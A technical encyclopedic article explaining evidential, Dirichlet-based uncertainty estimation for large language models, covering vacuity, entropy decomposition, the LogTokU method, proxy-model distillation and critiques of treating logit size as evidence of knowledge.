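# Evidential uncertainty estimation for large language models

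## What a Dirichlet distribution adds to a model's probabilities

Evidential uncertainty estimation is a family of methods for estimating how much to trust a machine-learning model's prediction. An ordinary classifier gives each possible answer a probability. An evidential method adds a number for how much evidence supports those probabilities. A coin that lands heads twice in four throws and one that lands heads 2,000 times in 4,000 both suggest a probability of one half, but only the longer run rules out a heavily loaded coin. The modern form of the approach dates from 2018, when researchers built it into image classifiers, and others have since applied it to large language models. Part of the appeal is that an evidential method needs only one pass through the network, whereas most older methods of measuring uncertainty need many.

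### Logits, softmax and hallucination

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network takes in the prompt and the text so far and computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. With z_k for the logit of token k,

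p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software draws the next token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the step.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards any information in their overall level. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the logit pairs (20, 18) and (30, 28), both of which become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

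OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". In the paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of lead author Adam Tauman Kalai, requesting a date only if the model knew it. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Errors like these, which contradict the training data or the outside world, are called extrinsic hallucinations. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the prompt, as when the same model counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Kalai and colleagues attribute the birthday errors to the lack of any pattern in language that predicts a birthday. By their argument, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, a model that has only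 learned to predict text should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

Measured hallucination rates have fallen quickly. In April 2026, the lowest rate on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, was 17%, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. By November, Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, had reported 4.2% for an unreleased Google model on version 1.1 of the test. But a benchmark rate describes a model as a whole. Users need a score for the answer they are reading, and the model's own probabilities are the obvious source.

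### What a flat distribution hides

The simplest such score is the maximum probability, the probability of the model's top answer. Ma and colleagues use two prompts to Llama 2 to illustrate how it misleads. When asked to name a president, the model gave its leading first token a probability of only 0.377, because it divided the probability among many correct names. When asked about the future of the universe, which physics has not settled, it gave most of the probability to a single hypothesis. Ranking the two answers by maximum probability would therefore rate the speculative answer as more reliable than the factual one.

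A flat distribution can therefore occur when the model has learned several right answers or when it has learned none, and a peaked one can be based on a lot of relevant training data or very little. This problem predates language models. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, pointed out that a classifier's prediction may be spread out because the classes overlap at that input or because the input is far from anything in the training data. For example, a network trained on handwritten digits might give equally spread-out predictions for a scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 and for a photograph of a cat.

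Statisticians call the two conditions aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when there are several acceptable or possible answers. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) write in *probly* that the outcome would stay unpredictable even if one knew the true probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. If a question-answering system has high aleatoric uncertainty about which president to name, this is harmless because any of the names would be acceptable. High epistemic uncertainty is a reason for the system to look the answer up or withhold it.

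Ma and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a question appears 3 times in one model's training data and 3,000 times in another's. In both cases, the answers are a, b and c in equal proportions. Both models should therefore give each answer a probability of one third, so these probabilities don't show how often the question appeared in training.

### Evidence, total strength and vacuity

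The Dirichlet distribution supplies the missing quantity. It is a probability distribution over probability vectors: a single draw from it is a complete set of class probabilities, such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). For K classes it has K positive parameters, alpha_1 to alpha_K, and its density at a vector p is

Dir(p | alpha) = (1 / B(alpha)) Π_k p_k^(alpha_k − 1)

where B(alpha) is a constant that makes the density integrate to one. With three classes one can picture a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one class and each interior point for a mixture, and the Dirichlet is a heap of sand on the triangle, piled up where the plausible mixtures lie.

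An evidential method calculates everything it reports from the alphas. Their sum, alpha_0, is the total strength. The mean of the distribution gives each class the probability alpha_k / alpha_0, which takes the place of the softmax output. The evidence for a class is the non-negative number e_k = alpha_k − 1, so a class with no evidence has an alpha of 1. Vacuity is K / alpha_0, which equals 1 when there is no evidence and shrinks towards 0 as evidence accumulates.

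The Dirichlet distributions with alpha = (2, 2, 2) and alpha = (200, 200, 200) both have a mean of one third for each class. Their total strengths, alpha_0, are 6 and 600, so their vacuities are 3/6 = 0.5 and 3/600 = 0.005. The variance of a class probability with mean m is m(1 − m) / (alpha_0 + 1), which gives each class probability a standard deviation of about 0.18 at a strength of 6 and 0.02 at a strength of 600.

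Evidence can naturally be read as a count of observations. *Prior and Posterior Networks*, a survey by Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), shows that if we start with a Dirichlet belief and observe N_k cases of class k, Bayes' rule gives another Dirichlet with N_k added to alpha_k. Starting from (1, 1, 1), observing the answers a, b and c once each gives (2, 2, 2). Observing them a thousand times each gives (1001, 1001, 1001), with a vacuity of 0.001. A neural network does not count observations this way, so it has to output numbers that behave like counts. Whether they do is disputed. In image tests, Hofman and colleagues found evidential models among the worst at recognising unfamiliar inputs.

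Implementing the formula correctly requires checking how the source paper defines alpha. Ulmer and colleagues and Ma and colleagues write vacuity as K / Σ(alpha_k + 1), which is correct if alpha stands for evidence. If alpha already includes the added 1, this formula adds it twice and gives (2, 2, 2) a vacuity of 0.33 instead of 0.5.

### Splitting the entropy

Vacuity depends on nothing but the number of classes and the total strength. A finer account starts from entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is: −Σ p_k ln p_k, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and ln K when all classes are equal. For a Dirichlet, the entropy of the mean splits into two parts:

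total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

Expected entropy is the average entropy of probability vectors drawn from the Dirichlet. It measures aleatoric uncertainty, the spread that would remain if one knew the right vector. Mutual information measures how much observing the true label would reduce uncertainty about which vector is right. If the model is already well informed, one more label would reduce that uncertainty only slightly, so a high value is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Ulmer et al. and Malinin and Gales call this second part "distributional" uncertainty. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) applies the same formula to language models and calls it epistemic.

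No sampling is necessary, because both parts have a closed form:

total entropy = −Σ_k (alpha_k / alpha_0) ln(alpha_k / alpha_0)

expected entropy = Σ_k (alpha_k / alpha_0) [ψ(alpha_0 + 1) − ψ(alpha_k + 1)]

mutual information = total entropy − expected entropy

Here ψ is the digamma function, which scientific computing libraries provide. For whole numbers, the difference between two digammas is a sum of fractions. With alpha = (2, 2, 2), ψ(7) − ψ(3) = 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 = 0.95. The total is ln 3 = 1.099, so the mutual information is 1.099 − 0.95 = 0.149.

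| alpha | Mean | Vacuity | Total entropy | Expected entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.5 | 1.099 | 0.950 | 0.149 |
| (200, 200, 200) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.005 | 1.099 | 1.097 | 0.002 |
| (4, 1, 1) | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.868 | 0.728 | 0.140 |
| (400, 100, 100) | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.005 | 0.868 | 0.866 | 0.002 |

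If the mean stays fixed, adding evidence lowers the epistemic part of the entropy and raises the aleatoric part by the same amount. When all the alphas are large, mutual information is close to (K − 1) / (2 alpha_0), so for a fixed number of classes it ranks predictions in almost the same order as vacuity. At low strength the two rankings can differ, as suggested by the small gap in mutual information between (2, 2, 2) and (4, 1, 1), which have the same vacuity.

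In the top row, where there is no evidence, the formula still classes three quarters of the entropy as aleatoric, because a typical vector drawn from a flat Dirichlet is itself fairly spread out. An aleatoric figure therefore means little when vacuity is high. Ulmer and colleagues relay a related criticism from the statistical literature, that a model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is itself uncertain early in training, which puts the accuracy of the whole split in doubt.

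### From belief functions to an image classifier

The idea of giving ignorance its own number comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. The theory distributes a unit of "belief mass" over sets of possibilities as well as single ones, and mass on the set of all possibilities represents ignorance. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) recounts how Audun Jøsang's subjective logic built on this theory in the 1990s to let probabilistic logic express ignorance. Each "opinion" in subjective logic corresponds to exactly one Dirichlet, which links it to statistics. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) treats this correspondence as crucial to the method. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir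 (2018) then had a neural network produce the opinions. They replaced the softmax layer of an image classifier with a function that outputs only non-negative numbers, used those numbers as evidence, and added 1 to each to get the alphas.

In this scheme each class has a belief mass of e_k / alpha_0, and the belief masses and the vacuity add up to 1. In a ten-class example from Sensoy and colleagues, a belief of 0.8 in one class and 0 in the others leaves a vacuity of 0.2. The total strength is therefore 10 / 0.2 = 50, the evidence for the favoured class is 0.8 × 50 = 40, and the parameters are (41, 1, …, 1). They also rotated an image of the digit 1. A conventional softmax network gave high probability to the wrong digits, 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and 5 between 110 and 130. Past about 50 degrees, the evidential network's class probabilities fell sharply and its vacuity rose. This behaviour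 requires a special training loss that rewards evidence for the right class and penalises evidence for the others.

### Two obstacles in language models

A language model's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, far more than the short, fixed list of classes an image classifier of this kind chooses from. Every token starts with an alpha of 1, so the total strength is 100,000 before any evidence arrives. The 40 units of evidence that gave one of ten classes an expected probability of 0.82 would give a token only 41 / 100,040, or about 0.0004. Raising that probability to 0.9 would take about 900,000 units.

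Evidential networks have also had problems in image recognition, at a far smaller scale. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) reports that on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, an evidential network reached around 36% accuracy, nearly 40% below a standard softmax model. The paper attributes the gap to examples for which the network outputs no evidence for any class. These examples produce no training signal, so the network cannot learn from them.

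Subjective logic also assumes that exactly one class is true, but several tokens can be right, such as "Barack" and "Abraham". Researchers have mostly avoided using the full vocabulary. Ma and colleagues keep only the tokens with the largest logits, and Nemani and colleagues experiment only on text classification, where a few labels replace the vocabulary.

The other obstacle is that a Dirichlet describes the choice of one token, while an answer consists of many. Li, Rügamer and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning*, develop their theory for a single token and note that one can treat a sequence as a series of such targets. This leaves open how to combine the tokens' scores. In a sentence about someone's birthday, the words "was born on" may have ample support while the date has little. If twenty tokens have a vacuity of 0.05 and the date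 has 0.9, the average is 0.09, which hides the uncertainty about the date. Different wordings of the same answer are a further difficulty, which semantic entropy addresses by sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning.

### How researchers score an uncertainty score

Published comparisons rely on four measures, two of which concern ranking. One of these, AUROC, is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. For example, suppose the positive cases are wrong answers, two wrong answers have uncertainties of 0.9 and 0.4, and two right answers have 0.5 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in three of the four wrong–right pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

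AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, averages precision, the share of flagged cases that are true positives, as the threshold loosens. In the same example, precision is 1/1 at the first wrong answer and 2/3 at the second, for an AUPR of 0.83. Random guessing scores the fraction of cases that are positive, here 0.5, so AUPR is hard to interpret without that fraction. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Malinin and Gales found that maximum probability detected an ordinary network's mistakes with an AUROC of 98.0% but an AUPR of only 26.6%. The network erred on 0.4% of the images, and when mistakes are this rare, even a good ranking puts many correct answers among the flagged cases.

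The remaining measures evaluate the probabilities themselves. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. If a model answers 100 questions with 0.9 confidence and gets 70 right, and another 100 with 0.6 confidence and gets 60 right, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.1. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The value of −ln p is 0.22 when p is 0.8 and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

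A well-calibrated model can still fail to give its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5, so its confidence score is useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

### Choosing by access

The choice of method depends first on what the model's owner exposes. A reader who has a model's raw logits but cannot train it can convert the logits directly into alphas with very little computation. However, the total strength may have no meaning after ordinary training. Malinin and Gales show that if alpha_k = exp(z_k), the mean of the Dirichlet is exactly the softmax output. Adding 10 to every logit then multiplies the total strength by about 22,000 but leaves every probability, and hence the standard training loss, unchanged. Ma and colleagues argue that training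 still constrains the scale of the logits. Log-probabilities, which some commercial services return, cannot replace logits here because they equal z_k − ln Σ_j exp(z_j), and the subtraction removes the overall level that the method relies on.

If a model's weights can be trained, the model can learn to output evidence. The usual tool is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the layer adds to it, giving W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Li and colleagues and Nemani and colleagues both take this approach. It requires training data for the specific task. A small added module can sometimes learn to output evidence while the original weights stay unchanged.

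When a model returns only text, its logits are unavailable. One alternative is to sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they agree, but each extra answer requires another query. Another is to use a different model's logits. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a proxy model that reproduces the closed model's responses and whose logits are used to construct the Dirichlet distribution. The resulting score measures the proxy's support for the answer, so it is informative about the closed model only to the extent that the two models have the same gaps in their knowledge.

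## Reading evidence from the logits of an unmodified model

The simplest evidential method for a language model does not change the model. Logits-induced Token Uncertainty (LogTokU), which Ma and colleagues proposed in 2025, treats the largest logits at each step as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution and calculates two uncertainties from them. It needs no training data or extra queries, and the arithmetic takes almost no time compared with generating the token. The method relies on the disputed assumption that a larger logit means the model was trained on a larger amount of similar text.

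### The procedure

For each token the model generates:

1. Take the K largest logits, z_1 to z_K, and ignore the rest of the vocabulary.
2. Set alpha_k = z_k and add the alphas to get alpha_0.
3. Calculate the aleatoric uncertainty, AU = Σ_k (alpha_k / alpha_0) [ψ(alpha_0 + 1) − ψ(alpha_k + 1)].
4. Calculate the epistemic uncertainty, EU = K / Σ_k (alpha_k + 1).
5. Calculate the token's reliability, R = 1 / (AU × EU).

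When the answer is complete, average R over its M least reliable tokens. That average is the score for the answer. (Ma and colleagues write K for both the number of logits and the number of tokens, which are separate settings.)

AU is the expected entropy of the Dirichlet, and EU is a form of vacuity. The denominator of EU is alpha_0 + K, so dividing top and bottom by K gives

EU = 1 / (mean of the top-K logits + 1)

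EU therefore depends only on the average of the top logits. Logits of (20, 2, 2) and (8, 8, 8) both average 8, so both have an EU of 0.11, although only the first set has a clear favourite. The reliability simplifies to (mean logit + 1) / AU.

### Four kinds of token

Each uncertainty can be high or low, which gives four quadrants. Ma and colleagues illustrate them with Llama 2's answer to a question about diabetes. The table shows the calculation for one set of logits in each quadrant, with K = 3. The last column is the maximum softmax probability over the same three logits.

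| Quadrant | Logits | AU | EU | Reliability | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: high AU, high EU | (2, 2, 2) | 0.95 | 0.33 | 3.2 | 0.33 |
| II: low AU, high EU | (6, 1, 1) | 0.63 | 0.27 | 5.8 | 0.99 |
| III: low AU, low EU | (20, 2, 2) | 0.53 | 0.11 | 17.1 | >0.99 |
| IV: high AU, low EU | (20, 20, 20) | 1.08 | 0.05 | 19.4 | 0.33 |

In quadrant I, no token has much support, as when Llama 2 recommended the metal chromium to diabetes patients in the medical answer. In quadrant II, one token stands out among weakly supported options. Llama 2 named the supplement glucomannan and then repeated the name, apparently because it was already in the text. The answer about the future of the universe also belongs in this quadrant. In quadrant III, one option has strong support, as in the fixed phrase "has been". In quadrant IV, several options have strong support, as with a comma that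 many other words could replace, or the first name of a president.

Maximum probability cannot separate quadrant I from quadrant IV, or II from III. LogTokU can, and this is the main argument for it.

The token with three good options gets the highest reliability in the table, 19.4, while the token with one sure option gets 17.1. The runners-up in (20, 2, 2) pull the mean logit down to 8, and the lower AU does not fully make up for it. This ranking is reasonable for a president's name, because any of the options would do, but it is wrong for a birthday. If three dates have equally strong logits, at most one of them is right, so a model choosing among them at random will be wrong at least two times in three. LogTokU does not measure whether a question allows several answers, so a developer has to know this about the task.

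Quadrant II is also hard to classify. Ma and colleagues warn that such a token carries some risk because the model lacks knowledge, but their question-answering experiments class it as reliable because the model still knows which answer is appropriate. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, a 2026 paper that shares two authors with the original, calls the same quadrant overconfidence and treats it as unreliable. The later reading fits the scores better, since quadrant II's 5.8 is much closer to quadrant I's 3.2 than to the scores of the other two quadrants.

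### How large logits flatten the aleatoric score

The small logits in the table make AU look more sensitive to differences between logits than it usually is. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2025) shows an example with next-token logits between about 8 and 45. At that size, AU barely changes with differences that determine which token the model will produce.

Suppose K = 10, the top logit is 30 and the other nine are 20. Softmax over these ten gives the top token a probability of 0.9996. The mean of LogTokU's Dirichlet gives it 30/210, or 0.14, because the method uses the logits without exponentiating them. If the top logit also falls to 20, the ten tokens become equally likely. The softmax entropy then rises from 0.004 to 2.303, its maximum for ten options, while AU rises only from 2.272 to 2.280.

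In the same example, reliability moves from 9.7 to 9.2, mostly because of the change in EU. So when logits are large and fairly close together in relative terms, R is mostly a rescaled mean logit, and a token whose probabilities suggest quadrant III can fall in quadrant IV.

Setting alpha_k = exp(z_k), as Malinin and Gales do, would make AU responsive again. But exp(30) is about 10 trillion, so vacuity would be nearly zero at every token. A developer who wants both signals can keep EU from the raw logits and replace AU with ordinary softmax entropy, though softmax entropy is a different score and would need its own validation.

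### Choosing K and handling negative logits

Ma and colleagues considered using every logit in the vocabulary and setting the negative ones to zero. They rejected this because much of the vocabulary has extremely low logits, which they regard as noise.

The value of K changes both uncertainties. Each additional logit is no larger than the ones before it, so a larger K lowers the mean and raises EU. For logits of 20, 18, 10, 4 and 3, EU is 0.05 with K = 2 and 0.08 with K = 5. The maximum AU, ln K, also grows with K. With K = 1, AU is zero and the reliability is infinite. Scores are therefore comparable only at the same K, and a threshold chosen at one K will not suit another. K is best chosen on questions with known answers and then kept fixed.

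Dirichlet parameters must be positive, but logits don't have to be. If the top three logits are −1, −2 and −3, the EU formula gives 3 / (−6 + 3) = −1, which is meaningless. One fix is to apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If none of the K logits is positive, alpha_0 is then zero and the AU formula divides by it, so the code needs a special case.

A smoother remedy appears in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which applies the idea to answers based on retrieved documents. It sets

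alpha_k = softplus(z_k) + 1, where softplus(z) = ln(1 + exp(z))

Softplus is always positive and is almost equal to z when z is large. Logits of −1, −2 and −3 give alphas of 1.31, 1.13 and 1.05 and a vacuity of 0.86, which is sensible for a token with almost no support. The method calculates the expected entropy of the next token separately for each document, and a low value means the document concentrates the evidence on a few candidates.

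This version also fixes an inconsistency in LogTokU. The AU formula treats the logits as the Dirichlet parameters, while the EU formula adds 1 to each, as if they were evidence. Adding 1 in both formulas changes the four reliabilities in the table to 3.0, 4.4, 13.9 and 19.4. The order stays the same, but the gap between one sure option and several good ones widens. The extra 1 hardly matters when all of the top K logits are 20 or more. It matters to anyone reproducing published scores, because two implementations that cite the same paper can differ on this point.

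### From tokens to an answer

Ma and colleagues average the reliabilities of only the least reliable tokens, because an average over a whole answer can hide one doubtful token. If five tokens have reliabilities of 19.4, 17.1, 17.1, 5.8 and 3.2, the average of all five is 12.5, but the average of the lowest two is 4.5.

The same rule works poorly with probabilities, because commas and other replaceable tokens have low probabilities and take up places in the worst group. LogTokU should put these tokens in quadrant IV, which leaves more places in the worst group for tokens that state facts.

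The number of tokens averaged makes a large difference. Ma and colleagues varied this number for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers. The figures are AUROCs for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Tokens averaged | Maximum probability | Entropy | LogTokU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.9% | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| 10 | 57.6% | 62.3% | 73.8% |
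| 25 | 68.4% | 72.5% | 79.8% |
| All | 66.1% | 68.8% | 69.1% |

LogTokU leads entropy by 11.5 percentage points with ten tokens but by only 0.3 with all tokens, so its advantage here depends on selecting tokens. The paper's main comparison uses the result for 25 tokens, the best of the seven settings tested. A developer should choose the number of tokens on separate data, because picking the best setting on the test questions makes the result look better than it will be in use.

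The best number of tokens also varies. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, LogTokU applied to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 did best with ten tokens, at 63.7%, though results from five tokens to all 128 differed by at most about 1.1 points. A fixed number also has different effects on short and long answers. With M = 25, a five-token answer's score is a plain average over all its tokens. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* instead uses the worst 20% of tokens, which would base that answer's score on a single token.

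That paper also defines reliability as −AU × EU instead of 1 / (AU × EU). The two versions rank individual tokens identically, but their averages can rank answers differently. Suppose the products AU × EU for two tokens are 0.05 and 0.30 in one answer, and 0.10 and 0.10 in another. The reciprocals average 11.7 and 10, which favours the first answer. The negated products average −0.175 and −0.10, which favours the second. The negated product gives more weight to doubtful tokens than the reciprocal does, so it is the better choice for finding a single invented fact in an otherwise accurate answer.

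Llama 2 splits some words into several tokens, such as "positive" into "pos" and "itive". To highlight doubtful words on screen, Ma and colleagues therefore score each word by multiplying the highest AU among its tokens by the highest EU. These two values can come from different tokens, so a word can look less reliable than any of its tokens.

They leave open whether averaging is the right approach. They do not know whether a sentence with moderate uncertainty on every word is more reliable than one with extreme uncertainty on one word and almost none elsewhere.

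### What log-probabilities can support

LogTokU needs raw logits, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge most commercial models do not return. Log-probabilities cannot replace them because they do not preserve the logits' overall level. For example, the logit pairs (20, 18) and (30, 28) have identical log-probabilities but EUs of 0.05 and 0.03. Log-probabilities are also never positive, so they cannot be used as alphas.

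They do support scores based on the shape of the distribution. Ahmed, Ong and DeLuca (2026), in *LogitScope*, calculate scores such as entropy, surprisal (the negative log-probability of the chosen token) and varentropy (the variance of surprisal across the vocabulary) at each token. As a demonstration, they reversed the word order of the preamble to the US Declaration of Independence. The average entropy of a small model's predictions rose from 1.70 to 6.33, and the average probability of the actual token fell from 0.55 to 0.09. None of these measures distinguishes (2, 2, 2) from (20, 20, 20). Exact entropy also requires the whole distribution, so a service that returns only the top few log-probabilities allows only an approximation.

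### Borrowing logits from a proxy model

Distribution-aligned adversarial distillation (DisAAD) trains a small open model, the proxy, to write like the closed model. It then runs the closed model's answers through the proxy and reads the proxy's logits.

The training set is small. In the experiments with GPT-4 and two open models as targets, the researchers used 100 prompts, half from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and half from the benchmark they would test on. For each prompt, they collected one answer from the target model at a temperature near zero, which makes the output almost deterministic, and 14 at higher temperatures. They discarded answers that were too short or repetitive, then kept the low-temperature answer and the nine others most similar to it. This gave 1,000 examples of what the target typically writes, not labeled for correctness.

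The proxy was a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA. Its training loss has two parts:

L = L_task + λ L_reg

L_task is the usual loss for predicting the next token of the target's answers. L_reg comes from a discriminator, a second network based on GPT-2 that estimates the probability that an answer came from the target. The proxy lowers its loss by producing answers that the discriminator mistakes for the target's. Training alternates two updates to the discriminator with one update to the proxy, and stops when the discriminator can no longer tell the proxy's answers from the target's.

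To score an answer, the proxy processes the prompt and the target's answer together and produces logits at every position in a single pass. The score is then computed as in LogTokU, with ReLU, the negated product and the worst 20% of tokens.

AU and EU depend only on the proxy's largest logits at a position, not on which token the target wrote there. If the proxy gives "Paris" a high probability and the target wrote "Lyon", the score at that token is the same as if the target had written "Paris", and the disagreement can affect only the scores at later positions. The surprisal of the target's token under the proxy would reflect the disagreement at that token, so it is worth calculating as well. LogTokU has the same limitation whenever the software samples a token other than the most likely one.

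With GPT-4 as the target, DisAAD reached an average AUROC of 73.2% over TruthfulQA, BioASQ and TriviaQA, while the best method that compares several sampled answers averaged 62.0%. However, the paper's control experiments suggest that little of this lead comes from the adversarial training. The table gives AUROCs on TruthfulQA. The control was the same Llama 3 model without DisAAD training.

| Target model | Untrained proxy | Trained proxy |
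|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77.8% | 80.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 78.0% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.3% | 74.8% |

For GPT-4, the best sampling method scored 66.1% on this benchmark, so the untrained proxy accounts for about four fifths of the improvement. The remaining 3 points are about as large as the ±2.8 the paper reports for the trained proxy's result.

The evidential formula contributes a similar amount. For GPT-4, plain entropy from the proxy's probabilities averaged 70.2% across the three benchmarks, against 73.2% for DisAAD. For Qwen3-32B, entropy averaged 69.1% against 70.0% for DisAAD, but was better on two of the three benchmarks. A developer could therefore start with entropy from an unmodified open model, and add the distillation and the Dirichlet only if they help on the task.

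The trained proxy also did better than the target's own logits in most comparisons where both were available. For Llama 2 70B on BioASQ, LogTokU scored 59.0% with the model's own logits, while DisAAD scored 70.5% with those of a model less than a twentieth of the size. The exception was Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, where the model's own logits scored 75.2% and the proxy scored 69.4%. The researchers attribute the proxy's success to overconfidence in larger models, and they found that an 8-billion-parameter proxy did slightly worse than the 3-billion one. The proxy's logits may instead mainly measure how hard a question is for language models in general, which would still be useful for flagging risky answers.

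### Later uses of the score

Other researchers have mostly used AU and EU as inputs to other methods rather than as final scores. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), Semantic Energy, a follow-up from Ma's group, combines logits with repeated sampling, so it no longer works in a single pass.

Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, applied LogTokU to a robot arm in a toy kitchen. The arm's controller works like a language model but generates tokens that encode movements. The researchers recorded entropy, negative log-probability, AU and EU for every token, and trained a classifier of about 300,000 parameters to decide from the whole sequence when the robot should ask a person for help. With step-by-step labels from an expert, the classifier was right 89% of the time on familiar tasks, compared with 48% for a threshold on entropy alone. The classifier received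 all four measures and could track how they changed over time, so the comparison does not show how much AU and EU contributed.

Zhou and colleagues averaged the model's internal activations at the tokens with the highest or lowest EU, then trained a small classifier, known as a probe, on these averages to predict whether the answer was right. Across three models and three benchmarks, this probe beat LogTokU's score in eight of nine cases. But a probe on the final token alone, which needs no uncertainty estimate, beat the averaged version in four of the nine, so selecting tokens by EU added little. LogTokU's score did worse than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens in seven of the nine cases, although one of those was a near tie.

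They also tested what happens when the prompt contains false information. For 3,000 questions with supporting passages, they had GPT-4.1 mini write misleading passages and sampled 15 answers to each question with and without them. They then looked at questions that a model mostly answered correctly on its own and mostly got wrong after reading the false passage. EU at the models' most confident tokens stayed low or fell on these questions, most sharply for Google's Gemma 3, whereas a useful warning signal would have risen. In a system that answers from retrieved documents, a low EU may therefore show only that the answer agrees with the document, which may itself be wrong.

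## Whether the size of a logit shows how much a model knows

Ma and colleagues argue that large logits are a sign of knowledge. They reason that training raises the logits of suitable tokens, and raises them further the more often similar situations appear in the training data. Softmax then discards information about how large those logits were.

The last step is simple arithmetic. The other two are less secure because LogTokU uses logits as evidence, but the loss that trains a language model does not depend on their overall level.

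### Equal probabilities, unequal evidence

Softmax is shift invariant: adding a constant c to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by exp(c), which cancels. The logit pairs (20, 18) and (30, 28) differ only by such a constant, and LogTokU scores them as follows with K = 2.

| | (20, 18) | (30, 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probabilities | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.88, 0.12 |
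| Mean of LogTokU's Dirichlet | 0.53, 0.47 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| Epistemic uncertainty (EU) | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) | 0.679 | 0.684 |
| Reliability, 1 / (AU × EU) | 29.5 | 43.9 |

The second pair gets a reliability about 50% higher, although the model would choose the first token 88% of the time in both cases. This is LogTokU's main strength if the extra 10 units reflect more training on similar text, but otherwise the score is partly noise.

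As in the earlier ten-token example, large logits flatten the Dirichlet's mean. For logits of (20, 18), the mean is (0.53, 0.47), while the model samples from (0.88, 0.12). The Dirichlet's standard deviation for the first probability is 0.08, so the model's 0.88 is more than four standard deviations above the mean. The Dirichlet therefore puts very little probability near the distribution it is supposed to describe.

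A developer can remove the mismatch by choosing a total strength s and setting alpha_k = s × p_k. With s = 38, the alphas for the first pair become 33.5 and 4.5, and the mean equals the softmax output. But the probabilities don't determine s, so the developer has to get it from another source.

### Splitting the training loss

Language models learn to predict text by minimising cross-entropy. If y is the correct next token, the loss is

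L = −ln p_y = ln Σ_j exp(z_j) − z_y

A constant added to every logit raises both terms equally and cancels. To support their view that training still constrains the scale of the logits, Ma and colleagues split L into the loss used in evidential deep learning and a remainder that they call a logits constrainer. With S = Σ_j (z_j + 1), the two parts are

evidential loss = ln S − ln(z_y + 1)

constrainer = ln(z_y + 1) − (z_y + 1) − ln S + ln Σ_j exp(z_j + 1)

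Their sum is L, as it has to be, because the constrainer is simply L minus the evidential loss. The same step would work with any function in place of the evidential loss, so the split is no evidence that cross-entropy training behaves like evidential training. If the first token is correct, the parts have these values:

| | (20, 18) | (30, 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential loss | 0.644 | 0.660 |
| Constrainer | −0.517 | −0.533 |
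| Cross-entropy | 0.127 | 0.127 |

Here the constrainer falls as the logits rise, so training on it alone would increase them. This happens whenever the correct token's logit is above the average. When that logit is below the average, the constrainer rises and the evidential loss falls, but the two changes always cancel, whichever side of the average the logit is on.

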